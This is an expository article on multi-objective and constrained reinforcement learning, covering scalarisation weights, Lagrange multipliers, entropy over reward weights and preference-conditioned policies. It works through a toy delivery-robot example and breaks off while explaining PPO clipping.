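# Keeping a spread of reward weights in multi-objective and constrained reinforcement learning

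## Vector rewards, constraints and the weights that join them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most algorithms assume a single reward, but many real tasks have conflicting aims. For example, a dam operator has to store water for irrigation, but a fuller reservoir raises the risk of a flood. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each aim. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one reward and places limits on the others.

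Both fields usually use a weighted sum to produce a single number, so somebody has to choose the weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the common practice as "a semi-blind manual process", in which an engineer guesses some weights, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and guesses again. A designer can instead use a probability distribution over the weights and add a term to the training objective that stops this distribution from shrinking to a point. The spread is meant to hedge against a wrong guess, but it does so only under certain conditions.

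### From a reward vector to one score

The standard model of a task with one reward is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With $d$ objectives, the reward at each step becomes a vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ of $d$ numbers. Summing these vectors over time and averaging over chance gives the policy's return vector:

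$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards.

Policies with vector returns often can't be ranked as they could be with a single return, because one policy may do better on speed and another on care. Pareto dominance is a weaker comparison that still applies. One policy dominates another if its return is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

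Ranking the policies on the front requires a scalarisation, a rule that turns a return vector into one score. The linear rule is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such weights is the weight simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. Fixing the total at 1 doesn't restrict the possible rankings, since doubling all the weights doubles every policy's score and keeps the ranking the same. Changing the ratios between weights can change the ranking, and what those ratios mean depends on the rewards' units. If the designer switches one reward from metres to kilometres, the same $\mathbf{w}$ expresses a different preference.

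*Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy* (Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues, 2026) drops the simplex and lets each weight range freely between 0 and 1. The weights (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are then different points although they favour the same policies, so part of any spread over these weights is a difference in scale, which does not change the best behaviour.

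The weighted sum is popular because the weighted sum of the returns equals the return from the weighted sum of the rewards, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. Once the weights are fixed, the task is therefore an ordinary MDP. Any standard algorithm applies, and there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes one definite action in each state. The survey also describes an interpretation of the weights from White and Kim (1980), in which only one objective is the true one, nobody ever finds out which, and $w_i$ is the probability that it is objective $i$.

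### A delivery robot

A toy example shows where the weighted sum falls short. A delivery robot makes one choice per episode, and each choice earns a reward for speed and a reward for care. Fast earns (1, 0), Careful earns (0, 1) and Middling earns (0.4, 0.4). The weight on speed is $w$, and the weight on care is $1-w$.

| Choice | Speed | Care | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
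|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fast or Careful, by coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Fast scores $w$, Careful scores $1-w$, and Middling scores 0.4 whatever the weights. Fast scores highest when $w$ is above 0.5, and Careful does when it is below 0.5. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so no weights make Middling the best choice. But neither Fast nor Careful dominates Middling, so Middling is on the Pareto front if the robot has to commit to one choice. An owner who wants a bit of both cannot select it by changing $w$.

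The bottom row of the table is a mixture policy: the robot flips a coin at the start of each episode to choose between Fast and Careful. Its average return is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates Middling. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with an example adapted from a 1982 paper by White, in which one state offers actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). They also show that mixtures of policies that are each best for some weights can reach every trade-off on the Pareto front, provided that random choice is acceptable. The blind spot of the weighted sum is therefore less serious than it first looks. However, the coin flip is never the sole winner in the table either, because it ties with Fast and Careful at $w = 0.5$ and loses to one of them at any other weight.

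Random choice is not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where it may be inappropriate for a doctor to flip a coin. Also, (0.5, 0.5) is an average over many deliveries that no single delivery achieves. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) contrasts a commuter who watches a monthly travel budget with one who cannot be late on any given day. The first cares about the utility of the average outcome, and the second about the average utility of single outcomes. These two quantities are equal for a weighted sum but can differ greatly for other scalarisations. Suppose the robot's owner uses the lower of speed and care as the score. The coin flip then earns 0.5 on monthly averages, which beats Middling's 0.4, but it earns 0 on each individual delivery.

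### Scoring a set of policies

When nobody knows the weights in advance, an algorithm typically returns a set of policies, or one policy that takes the weights as an input and so stands for a set. Researchers then need to compare sets. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the customary scores:

- Hypervolume is the volume of the region that the set's return vectors dominate, measured from a chosen reference point. Higher is better.
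- Sparsity adds up the squared gaps between neighbouring returns on each objective and divides by the number of policies minus one. Lower is better.
- Expected utility draws weights from some distribution, takes the score of the best policy in the set for each draw, and averages. Higher is better.

These measures behave very differently in the robot example. For the set containing only Fast and Careful, with $w$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, expected utility is 0.75. This is unchanged when Middling is added, as it should be, because no weights favour Middling. Adding Middling raises hypervolume from 3 to 3.16 when the reference point is (−1, −1), and from 0 to 0.16 when it is (0, 0), since neither Fast nor Careful encloses any area from there. Sparsity drops from 2 to 0.52, which looks like a large improvement, but ten nearly identical policies would score even better, close to zero.

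For this reason, Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume inapplicable when the owner's utility is known to be linear. In their reservoir experiment, one training iteration nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30 per cent. However, expected utility requires choosing a distribution over weights beforehand, and a poor choice makes the score meaningless.

### Constraints, and a weight that training sets

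Some requirements are not up for trade. A constrained MDP maximises one expected return while keeping expected costs within limits:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i \ \text{ for each cost } i$$

Any policy that breaks a limit counts as worse than any policy that respects them all, however much reward it earns. A limit can also be a floor, as in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2022). The robot's aim is to be as fast as possible while keeping its average care over deliveries at 0.8 or more. One careless delivery does not break this constraint. Careful on its own meets the floor with 0.2 to spare, but its speed is zero.

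The usual method folds the constraint into the objective. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, a price per unit of missing care, and forms the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V^{\pi}_{\text{speed}} + \lambda\,\big(V^{\pi}_{\text{care}} - 0.8\big)$$

Multiply out the bracket and the right-hand side becomes the return from the reward "speed plus $\lambda$ times care", minus $0.8\lambda$. No policy can change that last term. As Ying and colleagues point out, the Lagrangian is therefore just a value function with a combined reward, and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reads it the same way. Dividing through by $1+\lambda$ puts it on the weight simplex:

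$$w_{\text{speed}} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{care}} = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ is a reward weight. With $\lambda = 0$ the robot ignores care, with $\lambda = 1$ the two weights are equal, and with $\lambda = 4$ the weight on care is 0.8 and the other is 0.2.

The difference lies in who sets it. An engineer picks an ordinary weight, whereas training picks $\lambda$, by looking for a policy that makes $L$ as large as possible and a multiplier that makes it as small as possible. In practice the algorithm nudges $\lambda$ after each look at the policy:

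$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(V^{\pi}_{\text{care}} - 0.8)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Say the robot starts at $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$. It chooses Fast and earns no care, the shortfall is 0.8, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.4. The weight on care has gone from 0 to about 0.29. When the policy respects the constraint with room to spare, $\lambda$ comes down again, which, as *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, lets the optimisation attend to the main reward and the remaining constraints. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) moves $\lambda$ on a slower timescale than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each price before the price changes.

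Ying and colleagues derive an upper bound on the best multiplier, or weight, for each constraint. They assume that at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin, and that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the original one. The bound is the reward this safe policy gives up relative to the optimum, divided by its margin on that constraint. If the margin is small, the weight can be very large.

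*ReLOAD* (2023) warns that keeping the final $\lambda$ as a fixed weight typically produces a policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

### Measuring how spread out the weights are

Now put a distribution $p(\mathbf{w})$ over the weights. If it covers a finite list of weight settings, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the standard measure of spread is Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

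Two settings with probability one half each give an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and certainty gives 0.

For weights that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, giving the differential entropy, $h(p) = -\int p(\mathbf{w}) \ln p(\mathbf{w})\, d\mathbf{w}$. Unlike in the discrete case, a value of zero does not mean that there is no spread. If the robot's speed weight is uniform over an interval of length $\ell$, the differential entropy is $\ln \ell$, which is 0 for the range from 0 to 1 and −1.61 for the range from 0.4 to 0.6. As the interval shrinks to a single point, the entropy falls towards minus infinity, so a training objective that includes $\alpha$ times the entropy penalises that collapse more and more heavily.

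Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.37, but in the opposite direction it is 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When $q$ is uniform over $n$ settings, it equals $\ln n - H(p)$. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalising departure from the uniform distribution. A designer who has reason to think some weights are more plausible can instead penalise departure from a distribution that favours them.

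This literature uses two kinds of entropy that are easy to confuse. Weight entropy, with strength $\alpha$, measures the spread of $p(\mathbf{w})$. Action entropy, with strength $\beta$, measures the randomness of the policy's choice of action in a given state, and Ying and colleagues add it to their objective. A robot that draws $w$ at random and then takes the best action for that $w$ has spread-out weights but, for almost every draw, no action entropy. A robot with $w$ fixed at 0.5 that flips a coin between Fast and Careful has an action entropy of 0.69 but only one weight setting.

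Weight entropy also doesn't measure how varied the behaviour is. If the speed weight is drawn uniformly from 0.6 to 0.9, its differential entropy is −1.20, higher than the −1.61 for the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Yet the robot with the wider range always chooses Fast, while the robot with the narrower one divides its deliveries between Fast and Careful. Hayes and colleagues found something similar on their simulated reservoir. They sampled 30 weight settings uniformly across the simplex and trained a separate policy for each. The great majority of the policies ended up with nearly the same return, around −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for unmet water demand. This result comes from one small problem and one training method, but it suggests that an even spread of weights doesn't guarantee a spread of returns.

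## When a distribution over weights is a hedge, and how it differs from exploration

Suppose a designer is unsure of the right weights and draws a fresh $\mathbf{w}$ from $p(\mathbf{w})$ for every training episode, without showing the draw to the policy. The policy's return vector is then the same whichever weights come up, and its expected score simplifies in two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}\Big]$$

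$$= \sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,V_i^{\pi} = \bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the mean of the distribution. A policy's average score over the spread equals its score at the mean weights, so the same policy is best for both. For the delivery robot, a speed weight fixed at 0.5, one drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one that is 0 or 1 with equal chance all rank the policies identically. Drawing the weight at random only adds noise, so training needs more episodes to estimate the same average. When the weight is 0 or 1, for example, Fast earns 0 or 1 at random instead of a steady 0.5.

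An entropy bonus on the weights doesn't change this, because $\alpha H(p)$ does not depend on the policy. If training also adjusts $p(\mathbf{w})$, the bonus can move the mean. For example, spreading a distribution from a point at 0.8 to the full range from 0 to 1 moves the mean to 0.5. The robot may well behave differently afterwards, but a fixed weight of 0.5 would have the same effect.

The identity assumes that the policy does not observe the weights, that the objective is an average over the weights, and that the score is linear in the returns. If any of these assumptions fails, the spread of weights can matter.

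### Cases in which the spread matters

Suppose the robot's owner values either only speed or only care, with equal probability, so the true weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1). The last column of the table is the average of the square roots of the deliveries' scores.

| Behaviour | Score if only speed counts | Score if only care counts | Average | Worst case | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
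| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Careful | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Fast or Careful, by coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best choice for the true weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that learns the owner's weights before each delivery scores 1 every time, twice what any uninformed robot can average. The general rule follows from a theorem about the best achievable score, $V^*(\mathbf{w}) = \max_\pi \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^\pi$. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this score is convex in the weights, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Jensen's inequality then gives

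$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[V^*(\mathbf{w})\big] \ \ge\ V^*(\bar{\mathbf{w}})$$

The left side is the average score of a policy that sees the weights and responds to them perfectly. The right side is the average score of the best policy that does not see them. Knowing the weights never lowers the average score, but it raises it only if the spread includes weights that call for different policies. With $w$ uniform from 0 to 1, the informed robot averages 0.75 and the uninformed one averages 0.5. With $w$ uniform from 0.6 to 0.9, both average 0.75 because Fast is always best.

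The robot also has to see the owner's actual weights. If it instead draws its own $w$ from the same distribution, independently of the owner's weights, it chooses Fast half the time and Careful half the time and averages 0.5, just as it would by flipping the coin.

Worst-case hedging replaces the average with an adversary who chooses the weights after seeing the policy. If the adversary can use the whole weight simplex, it puts all the weight on the policy's weakest objective, so the policy's score is its lowest return. The coin flip scores 0.5, the best of the uninformed policies, but only if the adversary must choose the weights before the coin lands. An adversary who sees the result can put all the weight on the objective the robot neglected, and Middling's 0.4 is then the best an uninformed robot can do.

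The probabilities in $p(\mathbf{w})$ do not affect a pure worst-case answer. A designer who gives the speed-only owner a 99 per cent chance gets the same answer as one who gives it 50 per cent, as long as both consider the care-only owner possible. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, make the same distinction for uncertain environments. Domain randomisation, which trains an agent across varied simulations, maximises the average result, while robust training maximises the worst one.

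Training on the adversary's weights alone may not produce the right policy either. Park and colleagues show this with the three-action problem that Roijers and colleagues used, in which the actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The worst-case weights are (0.5, 0.5). At those weights the first two actions tie, so an ordinary algorithm may settle on either one, and each earns nothing on one of the objectives. Only an even mixture earns 1.5 per step on both. Park and colleagues break the tie by adding action entropy with strength $\beta$, which gives each of the two good actions the probability

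$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\beta)}}$$

This is 0.38 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.498 at $\beta = 0.1$. Without action entropy the tie remains, but a small amount gives almost exactly the right mixture.

A constraint can call for a mixture too. To meet the earlier floor of 0.8 on average care, the robot can choose Careful for 80 per cent of deliveries and Fast for the rest, which earns 0.2 for speed. No single weight setting selects this mixture, but the robot can produce it if it sees each draw of $w$ and one draw in five favours speed. An even split between a speed setting and a care setting would raise the entropy from 0.50 to 0.69 but lower average care to 0.5, which is below the floor.

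The remaining case is a non-linear utility. Taking the square root of the score makes the owner risk-averse, because going from 0 to 0.4 is then worth more than going from 0.4 to 0.8. With the square root applied to each delivery, Middling is worth 0.63 on average and every other uninformed choice in the table is worth 0.5. The spread in the weights causes this preference. If the weights were certain to be (0.5, 0.5), Fast would be worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, and would beat Middling. The value of Fast falls as the two possible speed weights move away from 0.5, and it equals that of Middling when they reach 0.1 and 0.9. No weighted sum selects Middling, so spreading the weights more widely will not produce the choice this owner prefers. An owner who instead takes the square root of the monthly average would value the coin flip at 0.71 and prefer it to Middling.

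### Weight entropy, action entropy and dependence on the weights

Several of these hedges work only if the policy's behaviour changes with the weights. Neither weight entropy nor action entropy measures this. The standard measure is mutual information, which for a single state is

$$I(\mathbf{w}; a) = H(a) - H(a \mid \mathbf{w})$$

The first term is the entropy of the actions pooled over many draws of the weights. The second is the average entropy of the actions once the weights are known. Their difference is the part of the variation in behaviour that the weights account for. In a task with many steps, the same formula applies to whole episodes instead of single actions.

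Each robot in the next table sees one of two equally likely weight settings.

| Robot | Weight entropy | Action entropy, given the weights | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees (1, 0) or (0, 1) and makes the best choice | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sees (1, 0) or (0, 1) and makes the best choice 90% of the time, the opposite one otherwise | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Sees (1, 0) or (0, 1) and flips a coin regardless | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
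| Sees (0.6, 0.4) or (0.9, 0.1) and makes the best choice | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Weight entropy is the same in all four rows. When the list of weight settings is finite, the mutual information between weights and behaviour cannot exceed this entropy, because observing behaviour can at most remove all uncertainty about the weights. The mutual information can still be zero, however high the entropy is.

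The coin-flipping robot is an example of collapse in a preference-conditioned policy. Its weights are still spread out, but it behaves the same way for all of them. The robot in the last row also behaves the same way for both settings, but in that case doing so is correct. Mutual information cannot distinguish the two robots, so a designer also needs their scores. High mutual information doesn't prove success either. A robot that always delivers carefully when the owner wants speed, and fast when the owner wants care, has a mutual information of 0.69 but scores zero.

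### What an exploration bonus is for

Most uses of entropy in reinforcement learning are for exploration, not hedging. An agent that has never tried Careful has no data on its reward. Rewarding action entropy keeps some probability on every action, so the agent continues to collect evidence about all of them.

Once the agent has good estimates, this randomness lowers its average score. At $w = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the robot's best policy under the entropy bonus chooses Fast for about 94 per cent of deliveries and averages 0.68, where Fast alone would score 0.70. The designer can recover the difference by reducing $\beta$ to zero at the end of training. In a worst-case hedge, however, the randomness is needed, because replacing the coin flip with whichever action happens to lead would lower the worst-case score from 0.5 to 0.

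Entropy can also widen the range of tasks an agent practises, and this use is closer to a spread of weights. Zhao, Sun and Tresp (2019), in *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms and hands to move an object to a requested position, or goal. The policy takes the goal as an input, just as a preference-conditioned policy takes the weights. It learns partly by replaying stored episodes, and early in training most of these end near the arm's starting position. The method therefore replays rare outcomes more often, by sampling an outcome that makes up a share $p$ of the store in proportion to $p(1-p)$. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become roughly 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, and their entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.06.

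The gain varied between tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added the method to a standard algorithm, the success rate rose from 39 to 76 per cent for picking up and placing an object, but only from 76 to 77 per cent for sliding one. After training, the user supplies the goal and the replay distribution is no longer used, but the policy must still be able to respond to each goal.

A wide distribution over reward weights can serve as the same kind of practice schedule. The designer can then discard $p(\mathbf{w})$ after training, if the policy still responds to its weight input and someone supplies the right weights. But if the draws themselves create the mixture that protects the user, the designer has to keep using the distribution. Al Ozaibi and colleagues use a meta-policy that chooses the weights for a lower-level policy. They intend its entropy bonus to play the second role, maintaining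 a distribution over weights and not solely aiding exploration.

### The reward changes that action entropy protects against

Action entropy does provide one proven form of robustness to a wrong reward. Eysenbach and Levine consider an adversary who sees the policy and then alters the reward within certain limits. They prove that, if the policy gives every action some probability, the ordinary return plus the action entropy equals the lowest return this adversary can inflict. Maximising that sum therefore maximises the worst-case return.

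The limits on the adversary define the protection. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe them most clearly. Let $\Delta r(a,s)$ be the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, with a negative value for an increase. Let $\pi_0$ be a reference policy, for example one that chooses uniformly at random. The training objective penalises the KL divergence from $\pi_0$ with strength $\beta$. (The paper uses the same letter for the inverse of this strength.) In every state, the adversary has to respect the budget

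$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\Delta r(a,s)/\beta\big) \le 1$$

If the adversary changes nothing, the sum is exactly 1 and the budget is already used up. To lower the reward for one action, the adversary must raise the reward for another. The most damaging permitted change is

$$\Delta r(a,s) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

It lowers the reward for actions that the policy favours over the reference and raises it for the others. The average reduction over the policy's own actions is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$, which is the penalty in the training objective.

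If the robot has $w = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and we leave out Middling to keep the sums short, Fast earns 0.7 and Careful earns 0.3. The best policy under the penalty chooses Fast with probability 0.88. The adversary's best move is to take 0.11 off Fast's reward, which requires adding 0.29 to Careful's. Both actions are then worth 0.587, so the robot has no reason to switch. Its policy earns at least 0.587 for every reward function within the budget.

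Eysenbach and Levine's version of the budget leaves out $\pi_0$. With two actions and an unchanged reward, the sum is then 2 instead of 1, so the original reward lies outside its own protected set. In the robot example, this version would guarantee 0.73, more than either action earns. Eysenbach and Levine also found, to their surprise, that raising the entropy strength shrinks the set. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both results to the constant that separates an entropy bonus from a KL penalty with a uniform reference, here $\beta \ln 2$. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes the value of the objective, which is what the guarantee concerns. With the reference included, the original reward is in the set and a larger $\beta$ gives more protection.

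Uncertainty about weights is different, because changing the weights rarely fits the budget. Suppose the true speed weight is 0.5, not 0.7. Fast then loses 0.2, Careful gains 0.2, and the budget sum is 1.54, which is over the limit. A true weight of 0.9 reverses the signs and gives the same sum. More generally, Jensen's inequality implies that a permitted change can never lower the average reward over actions, weighted by $\pi_0$. If it leaves this average the same, it cannot change any individual reward. Shifting the robot's weights always leaves the average of Fast and Careful at 0.5, so the set contains no other weights.

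For other tasks, shifting the weights may change the average. If a shift raises it, the opposite shift lowers it, and at most one of the two can be in the set. A designer who is unsure of the weights usually wants protection in both directions. One of Eysenbach and Levine's worked examples fits this pattern. Their reward includes a penalty for straying from a desired action, and the adversary halves its weight while slightly moving the desired action. Halving the penalty raises rewards, whereas doubling it would lower the average and would not fit the budget.

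The robot's policy can still do well under a reward function outside the set, because the budget only describes where the guarantee is certain to hold. If the true speed weight is 0.9, the policy earns 0.80, more than the guaranteed 0.587. It earns 0.5 if the speed weight is 0.5, and 0.12 if the owner values only care, both below the guarantee.

The adversary in these theorems can also alter the reward for one action in one state and leave the rest alone. An owner's uncertainty about the weights doesn't allow this, because changing the weights shifts the rewards in every state at once, by amounts that the reward vectors determine. The size of the adversary's set of rewards depends on $\beta$, which has no connection to anyone's beliefs about the weights.

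Raising $\beta$ far enough pushes the robot towards choosing Fast and Careful equally often. This is also its best worst-case mixture, but only because the rewards happen to be symmetrical. If Careful earned only 0.25 for care, the best worst-case mixture would choose it 80 per cent of the time and earn 0.2 on both objectives. An even split would earn only 0.125 for care.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments support the theory, though they do not test weights. On four simulated control tasks, they compared an algorithm that rewards action entropy with one that does not. Both did well on the ordinary reward, but only the first did well on the adversary's. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the adversary's reward is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability, and the first algorithm maximises the average of that quantity. Their tests with altered environments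 are more informative. In one task, a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Both methods worked with small shifts, only the policy trained with action entropy worked with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither worked with larger ones.

Action entropy can still produce a worst-case hedge over weights if the designer first changes the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove that for any collection of reward functions, such as one for each possible weight setting, there is a substitute reward on which entropy-regularised training finds a policy with the best worst case. The exact substitute is the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities, so the designer would need to know the policy already to compute it. They therefore tried an approximation that alternates between choosing a reward whose protected set covers the whole collection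 and finding the best policy for that reward. On ten small problems, each with five actions and five reward functions, it reached 0.91 of the best possible worst-case score. Choosing actions uniformly at random reached 0.60, and optimising each action's lowest reward reached 0.56. The approximation requires every reward function in full, so the designer still has to decide which weights are possible.

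## Training one policy across many weights, and getting varied behaviour from them

The delivery robot scored twice as much when it saw its owner's weights before each delivery. To get this benefit in a larger task, a designer trains one preference-conditioned policy on many draws of $\mathbf{w}$. This takes only modest changes to a standard algorithm, but the policy may learn to ignore the weights, or evenly spread weights may give outcomes that bunch on one part of the Pareto front.

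### The training loop

At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws $\mathbf{w}$ from $p(\mathbf{w})$ and adds it to the policy's observations. The policy acts, the environment returns a reward vector at each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the weighted return. Over many episodes it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})}\big]$$

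Most algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates future returns from the current state. Ambadkar and colleagues give the critic one output per objective, so for the robot it would predict speed and care separately, without weighting them. The critic still needs $\mathbf{w}$ as an input because the policy's later actions depend on $\mathbf{w}$. From the same street corner, a robot with a high weight on speed will score lower on care than one with a low weight.

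Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, reuse old experience under new weights. This works because neither the reward vector nor the next state depends on the weights, once the action is known. Suppose the robot drew $w = 0.7$, chose Fast and stored the reward (1, 0). The delivery was worth 0.7 at the time. If the algorithm replays it with $w = 0.2$, it is worth 0.2, and the same record shows what Fast would earn for a more cautious owner. For each stored step, the algorithm draws fresh weights and moves the critic's prediction towards

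$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w})$$

plus an action-entropy bonus. Here $\mathbf{Q}$ is the critic's vector of predictions, $s'$ is the stored next state, and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose there under the new weights.

Some algorithms learn only from fresh data and cannot do this. D3PO, the method of Ambadkar and colleagues, is one of these, and it keeps each step paired with the weights that produced it. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) use no critic in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*. Their method, preference-conditioned A-GRPO, runs 48 simulated trips at a time and compares each trip with the group's average. All 48 share one draw of the weights, because comparing a trip scored mainly on fuel with one scored mainly on emissions would not be very informative.

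### Choosing the distribution of draws

Kubo and colleagues draw the weights uniformly, apart from a small minimum on each one. The Dirichlet distribution is a standard generalisation, with density proportional to $\prod_i w_i^{\,c-1}$. When the concentration parameter $c$ is 1, the draws are uniform over the weight simplex. Larger values favour nearly equal weights, and smaller values favour the corners, where one objective has almost all the weight. For two objectives:

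| Concentration $c$ | Draws with speed weight between 1/3 and 2/3 | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | −0.24 |
| 1 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 48% | −0.13 |

A uniform draw has the highest weight entropy, but it rarely lands near the corners when there are many objectives. One objective gets a weight above 0.8 in 40 per cent of uniform draws with two objectives, but in only about one in 500 with six. Setting $c$ to 0.2 raises the six-objective figure to about one in four, so a designer who expects users with a single dominant concern has a good reason to accept lower entropy.

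Rownak and colleagues draw weights uniformly three quarters of the time and use exactly equal weights for the remaining quarter, so that the policy trains regularly at a central reference setting. Differential entropy is a poor guide to the spread of this mixture. It is minus infinity because a quarter of the probability is on a single point, yet most of the draws still cover the whole simplex.

They tested the method on a simulated heavy-duty truck with an electric drive and an engine that recharges the battery. The six objectives were fuel use, battery ageing, catalyst ageing, two kinds of exhaust emission and a measure of how well the exhaust catalyst was working. The battery also had to end each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55 per cent charge. After training, they tried 32 weight settings, including the corners. In one representative run, all 32 met the battery limit on all six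 test routes. Over ten runs, the average number of settings that met it ranged from 23.2 to 31.9, depending on the route. Training the policy once for all the weights took as long as training a policy for a single fixed setting.

A policy can meet the battery limit without varying its behaviour, so the spread in costs matters too. Across the 32 settings in the representative run, fuel cost varied by about 1 per cent, catalyst ageing by 8 to 13 per cent and the catalyst measure by 10 to 54 per cent. The policy clearly responded to its weights, although the battery limit left little room to save fuel. Hypervolume differed greatly between runs, so one run is weak evidence about the quality of the front. Rownak and colleagues also varied $c$ and the share of equal-weight draws. They report only that this did not change whether the policy met the battery limit at equal weights, so the effect of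 the mixture on the range of behaviour is unknown.

The experiment also exposed a problem with the constraint. A policy that meets the battery limit with random actions in training may still miss it in use, when it always takes its central action. The multiplier on the limit shrank by 1 per cent per update whenever the training trips met the limit, so Rownak and colleagues set a minimum value for the multiplier. They compared their method with a conditioned policy that had a critic and handled the constraint in the same way. Both met the limit on more than 99 per cent of late training trips. In use on one unfamiliar route, the policy with a critic met it for an average of 5.1 of the 32 settings, against 26.7 for theirs. The evidence for the minimum is mixed. Removing it shortened the period in which the equal-weights policy met the limit on every route, but changing its size had no consistent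 effect on the final result.

### When the policy ignores its weights

A conditioned network can reach a tolerable average score by behaving the same way for every $\mathbf{w}$, as the coin-flipping robot did. Ambadkar and colleagues designed D3PO to prevent this collapse. It extends proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a widely used training algorithm. For each action taken, PPO estimates an advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. It then raises or lowers the action's probability. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, PPO maximises the average of

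$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function holds $\rho$ within $\epsilon$ of 1, so an action gains nothing from moving further than that in the favourable direction.

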